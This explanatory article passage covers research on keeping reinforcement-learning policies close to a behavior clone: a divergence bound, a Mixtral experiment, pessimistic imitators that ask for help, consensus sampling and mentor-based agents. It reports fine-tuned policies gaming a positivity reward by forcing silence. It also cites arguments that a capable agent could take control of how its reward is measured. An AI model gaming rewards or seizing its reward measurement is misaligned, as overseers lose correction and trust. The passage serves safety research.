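$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{clone})\ \le\ \ln 2\,\big[K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d\big]$$

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function, E is the event, and d is a constant for the search code. The remaining term tells the search when to stop. It describes the target value v, which can be as close to the maximum as one likes, multiplied by the probability ξ that the mixture gave to the history so far. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which at worst makes the bound about twice as loose.)

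The bound covers all later actions together, however many there are. If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats of divergence. That is a lot for a single answer, but it is negligible over a million words, where an allowance of 0.02 nats per word adds up to 20,000 nats. A policy can also copy the clone without adding any divergence until the event arrives, then use its whole allowance afterward. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

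Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments, not on the theorem, to argue that maximizing the reward is harmful. Those arguments hold that a capable agent can get the most reward by taking control of how people measure it. If the reward captured everything the hospital wanted, the switch would be welcome. The theorem also doesn't give a value for d, so a developer can't use it to calculate a safe budget.

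### Why more demonstrations barely help

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound. More data help only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. In a ward that has been open for 30 years, most events that are easy to describe have already happened, so the next new event probably takes more bits to specify.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely weak. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that reaching step T is always a new event. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, and however much time has passed, there is always a later step with a number like that.

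This proof matters little in practice, because a ward will close long before it reaches that step. Better evidence is the same paper's observation that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets. A ward would likewise get new drugs, new strains of bacteria and new fields in the chart.

### The experiment with a language model

To test whether a real clone leaves the same kind of loophole, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, which had been trained only to predict text. In a written conversation, the fine-tuned policy played a teacher and the base model played the student. The reward was a separate model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded. Conversations ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

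An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. It either kept the policy from learning anything or became too small to matter once the policy found a high-scoring strategy. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it had learned too little.

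The policies learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are short, so many of them fit into one conversation. The 20-nat policies used much of their 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none, because the base model assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat policies didn't have enough nats to force silence every time, but they used most of them trying.

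GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy over 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

In another test, the conversations were twice as long but the budget stayed the same, which halved the allowance per token. Empty replies stayed about as common under the 10-nat policies and became more common under the 20-nat ones. This supports the advice about total divergence.

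The experiment shows that a modest budget is enough for a policy to switch permanently to simple behavior. It is weaker evidence about how much the clone differs from the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues argue that a teacher would keep answering with silence in fewer than one in 22,000 human conversations, so the policies probably diverged from human writers by more than 10 nats (e¹⁰ is about 22,000). That is plausible, but nobody measured the divergence. A budget of 10 nats would also let an optimizer exploit rare behavior in a perfect copy of the writers, so the result doesn't show that errors in the clone caused the switch.

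Two other parts of the theory went untested. No unprecedented event triggered the change, and the theory supposes a behavior that is simple because it is optimal, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues say that their systems were too weak to show the exact failure, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repeat this in the conference version of the paper.

### When staying close to a clone works

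The gap matters less if people trust the clone itself. Developers usually test a reference model before fine-tuning it, and if they trust the behavior they saw in testing, they want the fine-tuned model to stay close to the reference. But tests can easily miss rare behavior, and no set of tests covers situations that nobody anticipated.

Clones also have a proven benefit for learning speed. In the method that *Demonstration-Regularized RL* analyzes, a learner clones an expert and then practices in the environment with a penalty of λ per nat for departing from the clone. The proof of its main guarantee is short. Let π be the learned policy, E the expert and C the clone. The learner finds a policy whose penalized value is within ε of the best possible, so it can't be more than ε below the expert's:

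$$V(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|C)\ \ge\ V(E)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(E\|C)-\varepsilon$$

The penalty on the left is never negative, so dropping it gives

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ V(E)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(E\|C)-\varepsilon$$

The only divergence left is KL(E‖C), which imitation training makes small. To perform well, the learner needs a clone that assigns probability to everything the expert does. For the learner to be safe, the clone must assign no probability to what the expert would never do, but this proof does not require that.

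KL(E‖C) shrinks with more demonstrations, so the learner can use a heavier penalty and search a narrower range of policies. Up to logarithmic factors, doubling the demonstrations halves the upper bound on the number of practice episodes needed. But the constants are large. For a task with 25 states, four actions and ten steps, at δ = 0.05, the bound on KL(E‖C) is about 219 nats with 10,000 demonstrations and about 3.9 with a million.

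These results hold under different conditions from those Cohen and colleagues studied, so the two don't contradict each other. Here the expert is nearly optimal, the task restarts after every episode, the reward is the true objective, and the states are either finite in number or have a simple linear structure. The learner also deliberately tries actions whose value is uncertain, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward.

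A second version of the method learns the reward from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories that the clone produced. The clone is the right reference here because the learned reward is most reliable for the kind of behavior that people compared. The guarantee assumes that people's preferences follow the true reward, apart from random noise. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves similarly fast learning for a method that infers a reward from demonstrations and combines a KL penalty on the policy with a penalty on the reward, but that method doesn't use a clone as the reference.

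### An imitator that asks for help

Developers could tighten the penalty enough to prevent every harmful switch, but in Zhao and colleagues' coding experiment, a penalty that stopped reward hacking also blocked most of the useful learning. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the clone instead. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action. The imitator works in four steps.

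1. Keep a list of possible models of the doctors, each weighted by its starting weight and by how well it has predicted their decisions.
2. Going down the list from the most likely model, keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask a doctor to decide.

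Suppose two models remain. In a familiar state, one predicts a high dose 70% of the time and the other 60%, and both predict a low dose otherwise. The imitator gives the high dose 60% of the time and the low dose 30%, and asks for help the other 10%. In an unfamiliar state, one model predicts a high dose 90% of the time and the other 10%. The imitator then gives each dose 10% of the time and asks for help the remaining 80%.

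If the doctors' true policy is among the kept models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the doctors do. Lowering β raises ln(π/β), so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{imitator})\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{doctors})$$

and a limit on divergence from the imitator is also a limit on divergence from the doctors. The overdose gets a probability of zero, because the true policy never gives it, so any new policy that uses it has an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

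The true policy stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If |A| is the number of actions and θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The sum is finite, so requests for help must become rare in the long run.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible models of the agent, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which included a client request, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's bound on the sum, about 2 × 10⁵⁰, is not useful here, because each term is at most 1 and the sum therefore can't exceed 32,768.

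### What the remedy costs

The guarantee requires the true policy to be on the list of models, and no computer model of a doctor is exact. The user also has to set α well below w without knowing w. Too large a value may discard the true policy, while a smaller one keeps more models and leads to more requests for help, which someone has to be available to answer. In the worst case, the kept models disagree so completely that every action has a probability of zero, and the imitator can only ask for help.

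The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the list, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers every plausible account of what people would do.

Staying close to what people would do also limits what the new policy can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently superhuman" performance at best. In an online discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan stops working when someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that a system that can generalize from past rewards to a new situation can probably generalize from normal behavior too. The first reader wasn't convinced, because people can recognize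 that a cure for malaria is good even if they would never have taken some of the steps toward it. This limit matters for research, but it matters less on a ward that wants only modest improvements to its dosing.

### Agreement between models, and mentors in place of clones

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use a similar idea in a form that existing models can run. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

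$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities that the models give this answer}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If the algorithm rejects an answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains. The risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose one of three models always gives a harmful answer that the other two give one time in a million. With s = 2 and R = 4, the risk is at most four in a million.

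Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on image generation, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model and agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may agree so little on long answers that the method would nearly always abstain. The method also doesn't remove flaws that all the sources share, and neither does averaging reward models. For example, clones of the same doctors could all give the same small probability to something the doctors would never do.

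*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a trusted mentor directly instead of a clone. The agent maximizes expected reward, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, a large loss, even though actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or lower, the mentor takes over. The mentor only has to know a safe action, so nobody needs to model the mentor's whole policy.

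They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor or better at almost every step, and that its own optimizing policy never triggers a simple event before a mentor has. The second result no longer rules out an event once a mentor has triggered it. If a doctor acting as mentor once gives an extreme dose in an emergency, the agent may later give it too. The result also doesn't cover harms that take a long description. Like Solomonoff induction, the agent is an ideal that no computer can run, and it relies heavily on its mentors at first. With γ = 0.95, the schedule in the theorem has a mentor in control about a third of the time after a million steps, and about 6% of the time after a billion.
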